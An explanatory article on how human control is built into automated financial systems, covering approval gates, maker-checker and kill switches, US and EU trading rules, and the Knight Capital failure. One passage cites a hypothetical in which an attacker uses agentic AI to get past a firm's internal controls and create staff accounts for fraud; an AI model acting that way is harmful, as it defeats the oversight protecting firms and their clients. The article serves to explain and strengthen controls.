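# Human control built into automated finance: how it works and when it fails

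## What does it mean to build human control into a financial system?

Human control over automated finance means that people decide, or limit in advance, what a financial firm's software may do with money. Banks, brokers, insurers and payment companies use software to send orders to exchanges, release payments, score loan applicants and screen transactions for fraud, often without anyone looking at the individual case. Some firms now also use AI agents, which plan and carry out a task in several steps and use other software to act. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The report found that banks were adopting AI quickly for fraud detection, credit risk and internal controls, and more cautiously for core financial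 decisions in the front office, the part of a bank that deals with clients and markets.

When a firm says that a person controls automated financial software, it can mean either that someone has been told to check what the software does or that the software cannot act until someone approves the action.

### One payment rule, two systems

A bank whose written policy requires a second person to approve any payment above £10 million could apply that policy in two ways. In the first, an employee enters a £12 million payment and a colleague is supposed to check it against the paperwork and initial a form, but the payment leaves at its scheduled time whether or not the colleague has checked it. In the second, the payment software holds the payment until a second person logs in with their own credential and approves it.

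The colleague's check in the first bank is a procedural review, which staff are instructed to make but the system does not enforce. The second bank has an architectural control, which the system does enforce, so the action cannot take effect without it. The point at which the software holds the payment for a person's answer is called an approval gate. Staff at the two banks might behave identically for years, and an auditor who read only the policy could not tell the banks apart. The difference matters when the colleague is ill or busy, because the first bank's system will still let an unchecked payment through.

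Procedural review costs little, a manager can change it with a memo, and it can cover questions that nobody knows how to write as a software rule, such as whether a client's explanation for an odd payment is believable. Architectural controls also depend on staff following instructions, though for fewer things. The software checks a credential but can't check who is using it. If two colleagues share their passwords, one of them can both enter and approve a payment, and the log will show two people.

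### Three properties of an architectural control

The control has to cover every route by which a payment can be made. An employee may type a payment into a screen, a corporate client may upload a file containing thousands, or another program may submit one through a software interface. If the developers attached the second-approval rule only to the entry screen, a £12 million payment in an uploaded file goes out without any approval. The rule belongs at the last step that all payments share, just before the money leaves. Coverage also depends on how the bank worded the rule. If it applies only to single payments, someone can avoid it by sending two payments of £6 million to the same payee, since each falls below the threshold. A limit on the day's total per payee would close that gap.

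The system under control must also be unable to change the control. If the program that prepares payments can edit the £10 million threshold or add names to the list of approvers, it can bypass human approval. The FSB describes a related hypothetical case from the 2026 edition of a library of test scenarios produced by the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of UK authorities and financial firms. In this case, an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to get past a firm's internal controls, creates staff accounts, and then uses them for data theft, fraud and unauthorised transactions. Anyone who can create staff accounts can also create the second approver. A bank therefore has to prevent its payment software from appointing approvers or setting thresholds, and should require a second approval for changes to either.

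Finally, someone has to decide in advance what the control does when nobody answers. Suppose it is ten to six, the second approver has gone home and the £12 million payment is still waiting. The software can keep holding it, reject it at a deadline, pass it to another approver, or release it. Releasing it treats silence as consent, so the approver has only a chance to object, and the payment can go out without the approval the policy requires. Holding it keeps that requirement, but a late payment can put the bank or its client in breach of a contract.

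Designers may not build in human control because they expect a system to hand difficult cases to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, calls this a flawed assumption in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Without an explicit mechanism for deferring to a human, a system may register high uncertainty and carry on anyway. The handover can also fail because the person may not be ready to take over when the request arrives.

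### The forms of human oversight

The FSB lists six common forms of human oversight. The table below includes four of them, along with three terms from trading and payments practice that are not on the FSB's list. The right-hand column shows the answer to the question about silence for each, assuming the software enforces the arrangement.

| Arrangement | The person's part | If the person does nothing |
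|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves each action before it takes effect | The action does not happen |
| Maker-checker | One person enters a transaction and another approves it | The transaction does not happen |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches while the system acts, and can intervene | The system carries on |
| Human-in-command | Decides how much the system may do, and within what limits, but not each action | The system carries on within the limits |
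| Kill switch | Cancels the system's open orders or stops it from acting | The system carries on |
| Soft block | Reads a warning and can dismiss it to continue | The action waits |
| Hard block | None at the time; the user cannot dismiss the rejection | The system rejects the action |

The FSB's example of human-in-the-loop control is the approval of a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. Its example of human-on-the-loop control is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries by itself and alerts a human agent when it detects a frustrated customer. Human-in-command control is intended for highly autonomous systems, especially AI agents. The kill switch, as the FSB describes it, can range from a complete shutdown to a gradual return of the work from the machine to people.

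The two remaining forms on the FSB's list are harder to place on the same scale. "AI-in-the-loop" means that AI tools help people to monitor, for instance by raising alerts for staff to answer. Contestability gives the customer a way to appeal, say against a loan refusal. An appeal can correct a wrong decision only after it has been made, which would do little to help a bank whose £12 million had gone to a fraudster. The EDPS considers oversight during live operation the most consequential kind because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

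When the human does nothing, a human-in-the-loop system waits, while a human-on-the-loop system carries on. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, operating with a human on the loop, hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS's account of the investigation. Her job was to intervene, and the car did not need her permission to keep moving. Human-on-the-loop control depends on continuous attention, whereas an inattentive approver in a human-in-the-loop system mostly causes delay, at least until they begin approving without reading.

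Most systems combine several forms of control. The £10 million rule is maker-checker for large payments and human-in-command for smaller ones, because people chose the threshold and let the software release anything below it. The same software might have a hard block on payments to a sanctioned company and a soft block that warns of a possible duplicate invoice. Maker-checker is a version of what auditors call the four-eyes principle. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential version, where the second person reviews the first's decision, from a parallel one, where both judge without seeing each other's answer. Payment approval is normally sequential, so the checker reviews a transaction that a colleague has already judged to be fine.

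None of these names shows whether a control is architectural. The FSB defines human-in-the-loop as human approval of all decisions made by AI, and a firm could meet that definition by instructing staff to approve each decision or by having the software block decisions until someone approves them. The FSB's recommendations for AI agents include approval or dual authorisation above a set value. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final guidance of October 2026 also tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Here too, it matters a good deal whether the software enforces the trigger or the agent is only instructed to ask.

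### Four conditions of effective control

A person has effective control when they have the information, time, authority and technical means to change the outcome, and use them when needed. This definition adapts one that the EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). That paper defines an overseer as effective if and only if they have causal power (they can change the result), epistemic access (they understand the situation), self-control (they control their own actions) and fitting intentions (they are willing to do the job). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as acting autonomously and staying focused on the task.

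The EDPS's version has agency in place of self-control, meaning the operator can override the system when appropriate. It treats time separately, as something the organisation must provide. In finance, time belongs on the main list because deadlines and the speed of the machines so often determine whether a person can act at all. The definition still includes willingness, through the words "use them when needed".

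Approvers need information that could reveal the error. An approver who sees an amount and a payee's name can catch a payment of £120 million that should have been £12 million, if they know the correct figure, but can't tell that a fraudster changed the payee's account number yesterday unless the screen shows the change. Adding explanations does not always help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The experiment was in medicine, but a simple summary beside a payment's "approve" button could plausibly have a similar effect.

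The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. In the EDPS's example, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows a traffic offence. If 120 payments reach one approver in the last hour before the bank's cut-off, the approver has thirty seconds for each. That may be enough to compare two numbers, but it is not enough to read a contract. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that reviewers do no other work while reviewing.

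A formal right to override an automated system can have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much support each received. Advisers could formally override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A junior approver at a bank who would have to reject a payment from the head of a trading desk may be in a similar position. The EDPS's checklist addresses this with "stop-the-line" authority, a formal right to halt the whole system over a suspected systemic fault without risk of reprisal. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found a related gap in 2026. Some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up governance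 for them, and when risks emerged there was no clear route for challenging a decision.

The controls for intervening have to work while the operator can still change the outcome. Pressing "reject" after a payment has been sent only records the operator's disagreement. The controls also have to be easy to find and use. The EDPS checklist includes items on accessible override commands and on measuring how quickly operators react.

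Sterz and colleagues point out that how much of each condition a person needs depends on the task. The same review might therefore be effective in one setting and useless in another. But having more than enough of one condition does not make up for lacking another. For example, an approver who has every document and plenty of time to read them still has no control if a manager has forbidden rejections.

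### A decision point and a good decision

An approval gate helps with some of these conditions more than others. It provides the technical means to stop a payment, since the payment cannot leave without the approver. It helps with time because the payment is held until the approver acts, although the bank's cut-off still applies. It can give the approver information if the designers put the right facts on the screen. It does not provide authority, which comes from the approver's managers. The bank can therefore guarantee that someone with the right credential had the chance to refuse before the money moved, but not that the person decided well.

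Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that employees can be formally responsible for reviewing an automated system's output without exercising real control over it. Between 2016 and 2019 the government matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices where the figures differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing and validating the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy. The EDPS judges that the staff had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to override the system. Software that required an employee's approval before each notice went out would have changed little, because the same employees would have been approving the notices under the same targets.

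Targets are only one cause. Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. The task may also be beyond them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that firms install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and so can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. That may be enough for a £12 million payment with an invoice attached, but it is much less clear what "looks acceptable" would mean for a credit score that a model derived from hundreds of variables.

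A gate also creates a record of who approved each payment, and that record can mislead. After a loss, the approver's name is the easiest thing to find, but an approver who had thirty seconds and could not see the changed account number never had the control that the record implies. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. The finding concerns how people judged their own position, so it cannot show that oversight without a real choice produces worse outcomes. It does suggest that people in such a role notice how little depends on them, which gives them little reason to review carefully.

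Having a human reviewer can also weaken the rest of the system. The EDPS warns that organisations may test less thoroughly if they assume that human checks will catch any problems. In its checklist, it states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design, and should not go into production until its owners have properly mitigated the risks. By that standard, a bank whose second approvers regularly stop bad payments has a useful check but should worry about what keeps producing those payments.

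## Which human controls must an automated trading system contain?

Securities law requires firms that trade on exchanges to use some of these forms of control. In the United States the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. In the European Union it is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The United Kingdom kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The US and EU rules both require automatic checks on orders before they reach the market, but they don't require a person to approve each order. They leave people to set the limits, watch the trading and deal with exceptions.

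### The path of one order

A trading algorithm can buy £1 million of a company's shares without anyone having to review the purchase. But under RTS 6, someone designated by senior management must first authorise the algorithm's deployment, and must also authorise any substantial update to it. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. RTS 6 does not require the software to block an algorithm that lacks authorisation, so at some firms this step may be only a procedural review.

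The decision then goes to the order system, where a second algorithm works out how to buy the shares without driving up the price. It might split the £1 million "parent" order into 100 "child" orders of £10,000 and send them over an hour. A trader can watch its progress, change its settings or cancel what remains. If a firm wants a person to approve its trades, the most sensible point is before the order is split, when there is one decision to review and a minute's delay probably costs little.

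Pre-trade controls then automatically check each child order's price, size and value, and block any order that fails before it leaves the firm. People set the thresholds beforehand and decide what to do about blocked orders. They also have to choose which totals the software checks. If the second algorithm gets stuck in a loop and sends its 100 child orders ten times over, each order is still only £10,000 and passes the check, but the firm buys £10 million of shares. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that firms should check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders.

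At the exchange, an order either trades at once or waits in the order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell. A person can cancel a waiting order but not a completed trade, because the firm then owes someone money or shares. The exchange has its own controls, including circuit breakers that pause trading after a large price move, but the trading firm's staff do not operate them.

### The US Market Access Rule

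Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US exchange, so a hedge fund trades there electronically under its broker's identifier. Before 2010, some brokers let customers' orders go straight to the exchange without any checks, a practice known as "naked" access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the release that adopted the SEC's market access rule, includes an estimate that naked access made up 38% of average daily volume in the US stock market. These brokers might not know what was trading in their names and had no way to control that trading. Some relied on their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place.

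The rule ended naked access by making the broker check orders before they enter the market. The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. If a customer has used $49 million of a $50 million limit, an order for another $2 million does not go through. The controls must also block orders that appear to be erroneous, such as those priced unreasonably far from the market. The SEC cites a day in September 2008 when Google's shares reportedly fell by as much as 93% after one market participant sent a stream of erroneous orders. Other checks block orders in securities that the customer may not trade and keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems. Surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately.

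The SEC's rule lets the broker choose the thresholds, provided they are "appropriate", so the strength of the control depends on a number the broker picked before trading began. If a customer normally trades $1 million a day, a $50 million limit would offer little protection against a runaway program, but nobody would notice the weakness on an ordinary day.

The broker must also keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control, for the same reason that a payment system must not be able to edit its own limits. A hedge fund that reaches its limit halfway through a purchase has to ask the broker to raise it. The SEC's main exception lets the broker allocate specific controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer. The broker needs a reasonable basis for thinking that this customer can apply them more effectively, given its relationship with the ultimate client.

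The broker must review at least once a year whether its controls work. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Certification gives one senior person a strong reason to scrutinize the controls, but it cannot stop an order already on its way to the exchange. Knight Capital was already subject to the rule in 2012, when its faulty software sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market.

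### Limits and overrides in RTS 6

The European Commission was more specific about what the software must check. Article 15 requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range, and maximum order values and volumes. It also limits the number of messages a firm can send to submit, change or cancel orders. Firms must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it.

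Article 15 of RTS 6 also requires a throttle on repeated execution. After a strategy has run a pre-set number of times, the trading system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle set at two runs would have stopped the looping algorithm in the earlier example at £2 million. This requirement comes close to human-in-the-loop control because trading stays off if nobody responds.

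An automatic check can block a legitimate order. For example, a client selling an unusually large holding may exceed a maximum order value that is normally appropriate. Article 15 of RTS 6 lets the firm submit such an order, but only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade and on a temporary basis. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorise it. An individual order can therefore need human approval under RTS 6, but only after it has failed an automatic check. The article does not specify who the designated individual should be or bar the trader from the role, but the trader could not act alone because risk management must also verify the exception.

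ESMA divides pre-trade controls into hard blocks, which RTS 6 requires, and soft blocks, which ESMA strongly recommends. ESMA does not count a check as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. Even with a third party's consent, this should not be possible without a thorough review of the settings, and risk management and compliance staff should take part in any change. It is unclear how this fits with Article 15, which lets one order through without changing the limit. ESMA presumably does not mean to abolish that exception, since it expects firms to have written procedures for using it.

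Soft blocks have lower thresholds than hard blocks. ESMA recommends that soft blocks take some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the order's details. A warning that disappears with a click is easy to ignore. In 2022, a Citigroup trader ignored such warnings on an order that was far too large.

### Monitoring and the kill switch

Article 16 of the European Commission's regulation requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor its trading in real time while the firm is sending orders. The same duty falls on the risk management function or an independent risk control function, which must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. Under ESMA's guidance, the head of a trading desk does not count as independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge them.

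The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it. The people who receive the alert must respond "in a timely manner", but Article 16 sets no specific deadline for them. The firm must have a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible, which may include an orderly withdrawal from the market. The firm must also test its communication channels periodically, including out of hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

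Article 12 requires a kill switch, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. To cancel orders selectively, it has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

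Cancelling an algorithm's orders does not necessarily stop it from sending more. RTS 6 covers shutting down the algorithm separately, in Article 14 on business continuity. The firm needs arrangements for shutting it down without creating disorderly trading conditions, a policy on when to use the kill switch, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. A firm that switches off its trading program may still hold, say, £10 million of unwanted shares, and someone has to decide what to do with them.

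The US rule gives the broker sole control of the checks, so the broker can raise a threshold or cut off a customer. It does not set out comparable steps for overriding a limit or cancelling all orders at once.

| What people do | Market Access Rule (US) | RTS 6 (EU and UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | The broker sets credit, capital and error thresholds | The firm sets price, value, volume, message and repetition limits |
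| Watch | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and an independent risk function monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Override | The broker can change its own thresholds | Risk management verifies and a designated person authorises, for one trade |
| Stop | The broker can block further orders | The firm can cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
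| Approve each order | Not required | Not required |

### Why nobody has to approve each order

The SEC justified pre-trade checks with the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The example also explains why the SEC did not rely on human approval, since a firm that gave a person ten seconds to approve each order would need 10,000 approvers working at the same time.

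Those 10,000 people would probably approve the faulty orders anyway, because they would see one order at a time and each is worth an unremarkable $6,000. The fault is visible only in the total, so software that keeps a running total can catch it.

Requiring approval for every order could also increase the risk of loss for firms such as market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell at stated prices. They have to update those prices as the market moves. A price that waits ten seconds for approval may be wrong by the time it reaches the exchange, and faster traders would take advantage of it.

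These reasons are much weaker for slow trading. A fund that adjusts its holdings once a day could easily have a manager approve the list of parent orders, and neither rule prevents it. ESMA notes that a trader may have to authorise orders, one by one or in groups, before they go to the market. The regulators did not make this compulsory even for slow trades, probably because they had a different aim. The SEC wanted to limit brokers' financial exposure and stop errors from spreading across connected markets. Checks on price and size can do that without anyone judging whether a trade is a good idea, so they will not stop a bad investment of modest size.

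### What regulators said about AI-driven trading in 2025 and 2026

Under EU rules, trading can count as algorithmic even when a person authorises every order before it goes out. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention", and some firms may argue that a trader's approval takes them outside the definition. ESMA rejected this argument in its briefing of February 2026, which treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm has determined the price, timing or quantity of an order. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, warns that ESMA's reading could catch seemingly basic order processing.

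The briefing is not binding, but it implies that human approval cannot replace the automatic checks, so a firm that adds an approval gate still needs the price collars, the limits and the kill switch. This seems right, because an approver can see little in a single order.

RTS 6 does not specifically address AI. ESMA describes firms that use techniques such as deep learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It expects these firms to design their pre-trade controls around the full range of signals the model might produce, including those from non-deterministic technology, which can give different answers to the same input. ESMA also says that firms should consider retesting after they retrain a machine learning component, and warns that a series of small recalibrations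 can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Such gradual change weakens the original authorisation, because the model now trading may be quite different from the one a person approved.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. ESMA says that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although the list is subject to annual review. RTS 6 therefore remains the main source of mandatory human control over AI trading in the EU.

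The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, were complying with RTS 6. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that breached them could not leave the firm's own gateway. The weaknesses were mostly in the human arrangements around the software. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one.

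The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments and validation reports, a data request and meetings. Its finding that the controls were adequate is therefore weaker evidence than a live test would have been, and it covers only ten firms. The review created no new requirements, but the FCA gave each firm feedback and asked for formal attestations of progress where it thought appropriate. A 2024 EU exercise, which followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, had a similar result. ESMA reports that most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices often differed and were not always robust.

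The US rule applies regardless of what kind of program produced an order, so an order from an AI agent has to pass the same thresholds as one a trader typed in. The SEC holds the broker legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whether the broker is trading for itself or for a customer.

### Approval steps in AI trading agents

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) divides a trading agent into four layers, which gather data, reason about it, generate a strategy and execute trades under controls. Gong predicts "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised co-pilots, monitoring systems and constrained execution modules inside human decision processes. The paper is mainly conceptual, and its empirical part measures how markets repriced after announcements about the capabilities of AI agents, not how many firms require human approval.

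*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, covers 185 studies. In 80 of these, the researchers built a system that outputs tradable actions and evaluated those actions in backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live trading. Of these 80 studies, 50 reported splitting their data chronologically, 48 reported controls for survivorship bias (the error of testing only on companies that are still around), 47 reported explicit transaction costs, and 47 reported how their orders would be executed. These counts help readers judge how realistic the tests were, but they do not show how many of the systems let a person refuse a trade.

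In the survey's diagram of the general decision loop, the agent validates a candidate trade through forward planning or reflection, and an execution module turns the decision into orders under risk constraints. Reflection may well improve the agent's decisions, but the system is still checking its own proposal. The SEC rules this out for limits by requiring that they be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. Researchers have little reason to include a human approver in a backtest, where software replays past prices and no money moves. A broker that connected one of these agents to an exchange would have to send its orders through pre-trade controls that the agent could not change, but could choose whether to add a human approval step.

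## Can a person stop a fast trading system in time?

EU rules require a kill switch and an alert within five seconds, but neither determines how long a person takes to decide what to do. At Knight Capital, a US broker, senior staff noticed unusual positions when the market opened on 1 August 2012, yet the firm's software kept sending faulty orders for about 45 minutes. People can act sooner if they already know when to disconnect a system, but in the fastest failures only an automatic limit can keep the loss small. Stopping a system can also do harm, by leaving the firm with positions it doesn't want and removing orders that other traders were relying on.

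### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Part of that went through SMARS, a router that received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to the market. The SEC traced the failure to an update to this router (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

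The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function that it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A server that still had the old code would therefore start running Power Peg when it received an order with the flag on.

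Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. The SEC says a simple double-check could have averted the event. A stronger safeguard than this procedural review would have been to make the router refuse to connect to the market unless all eight servers were running the same code.

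A change Knight made in 2005 had made Power Peg dangerous. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders for a parent order that was already filled. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

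The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. If someone had followed up on the first one, Knight would have had 89 minutes to find the missed server before the 212 orders that caused the losses reached the market.

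Once the market opened, the eighth server turned those 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that Knight used for, among other things, trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open on PMON, a monitoring tool that showed positions only after the trades had happened. PMON generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so staff had to know the limit already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

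The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. It was reasonable to suspect that code because Knight had just installed it. But those servers still contained Power Peg, and removing the new code caused more incoming orders to activate Power Peg.

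The team could have disconnected the router to stop the orders and the losses, and then looked for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A technician who decided alone to disconnect the router would have cut off a large broker's customers at the busiest time of the morning, possibly for a fault that a colleague was about to fix.

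By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short a net $3.15 billion in another 74. Selling short meant that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

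### What each minute costs

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of what a delay costs:

**loss ≈ loss rate × (detection time + decision time + time for the stop to take effect)**

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until someone notices it. Decision time is how long that person takes to decide to stop the system. The last term is the delay after they press the button, such as the time an exchange needs to process the cancellations.

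Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a firm that received an alert after five seconds and had a person stop trading two minutes later would lose about $21 million, even if the stop worked at once. The table applies Knight's averages to several response times and adds together the shares bought and the shares sold short.

| Time until the orders stop | Positions built up | Loss |
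|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 2 minutes 5 seconds | $308 million | $21 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

In the two-minute case, an instant alert would save less than $1 million, while halving the response time would save about $10 million. A firm with fast alerts therefore has much more to gain from helping people decide faster than from speeding up its alerts.

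These figures are averages, and the real rate cannot have been constant, because the failed repair activated Power Peg on more servers partway through and Knight's own trading moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A firm that pushes up the price of shares it is buying by mistake will probably lose more per share as it goes on. The first two minutes might therefore have cost well under $21 million, since Knight could have sold a small position without moving the price much.

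The formula also leaves out losses that occur after the orders stop. Knight's loss came from positions it still had to close, and the final figure depended on the prices it got for them. A more complete formula would add the cost of closing positions, which can be large even if the orders stop immediately.

The SEC did not report how much of Knight's 45 minutes went to detecting the problem and how much to deciding what to do. But senior staff saw the positions at the open, so most of the delay seems to have come after someone knew something was wrong, and a louder alarm might not have helped much. The technicians could have acted without knowing about Power Peg if they had been instructed to disconnect the router when the account passed $2 million and nobody could explain why within a minute.

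### A limit that acts before the order leaves

The SEC suggested a control that would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. It would have blocked further child orders once those already sent added up to the customer's full order. Nobody would have had to notice a problem on a screen, so the time people took to detect it and decide what to do would not have affected the loss.

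Knight could also have used the $2 million limit it had already set. Its positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute that morning, a rate that would take the account past $2 million in less than a second. If Knight had linked the limit to the router, the router would have stopped before a five-second alert was due. Knight could then have lost no more than $2 million on a $2 million position of purchased shares.

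That calculation assumes the limit includes orders that have left the firm but have not yet traded. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they did not count outstanding orders. Such a limit takes effect late, because a router making about 1,500 trades a second can send many more orders before the results of the earlier ones come back. The software has to count each order as soon as it goes out, as RTS 6 requires for its own order limits.

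Knight had some automatic controls. One of its trading groups had certain strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. SMARS had a price control that kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. But this control did not apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the open, which included all 212 orders that triggered Power Peg.

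Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident the previous October, when one desk kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to generate live quotes on Monday morning. In response, the firm made that desk's system stop quoting automatically after it received a trade, limited it to market hours and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. One of those systems, SMARS, also needed an automatic stop.

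An automatic limit will sometimes stop a router that is working properly, perhaps on an unusually busy morning. Someone then has to decide whether to restart it. The firm may lose business while they decide, but the router isn't adding to the firm's positions. They are much better off than Knight's technicians, who were trying to work out the cause while thousands of orders went out.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

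If Knight had used a kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, going by the averages in the table. Closing them quickly could have moved prices against the firm, while closing them slowly would have left it exposed to further market moves.

Knight's long and short positions partly offset each other. Its purchases exceeded its short sales by about $350 million, so a general rise or fall in share prices would have done less damage than if the whole $6.65 billion had been long or short. The offset gave much less protection against the stocks it had bought falling while the ones it had sold short rose.

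A kill switch can also stop a program before it finishes a hedge, a second trade meant to offset the risk of the first. Suppose a market maker buys $10 million of an exchange-traded fund and plans to sell $10 million of stock-index futures as a hedge. If staff press the switch when the program has bought all the fund shares but sold only $6 million of futures, the firm is left with a $4 million unhedged position. A 5% fall in the market would then cost it about $200,000, even if the original fault is no longer doing any harm.

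A partial stop can reduce this risk. The software blocks any order that would increase the firm's risk but still allows orders that would reduce it. This works only if the software has accurate information about the firm's positions. Knight's monitoring tool lacked this information that morning, so an immediate full stop would probably have been better. A firm with reliable position data but a malfunctioning trading model might prefer the partial stop.

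Stopping a trading system can also harm other traders. A market maker's waiting orders add to the market's liquidity, which is the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much. If one firm cancels its orders, its competitors can usually take over. If many firms cancel at once because their risk systems all react to the same price fall, sellers may find almost no buyers. Each firm's decision to stop may be sensible, but together these decisions can make the fall worse.

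### The five-second pause on 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC investigated it with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Their *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* describes two liquidity crises, one in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, and the other in individual stocks. The exchange paused trading in the E-Mini, but the crisis in individual stocks continued.

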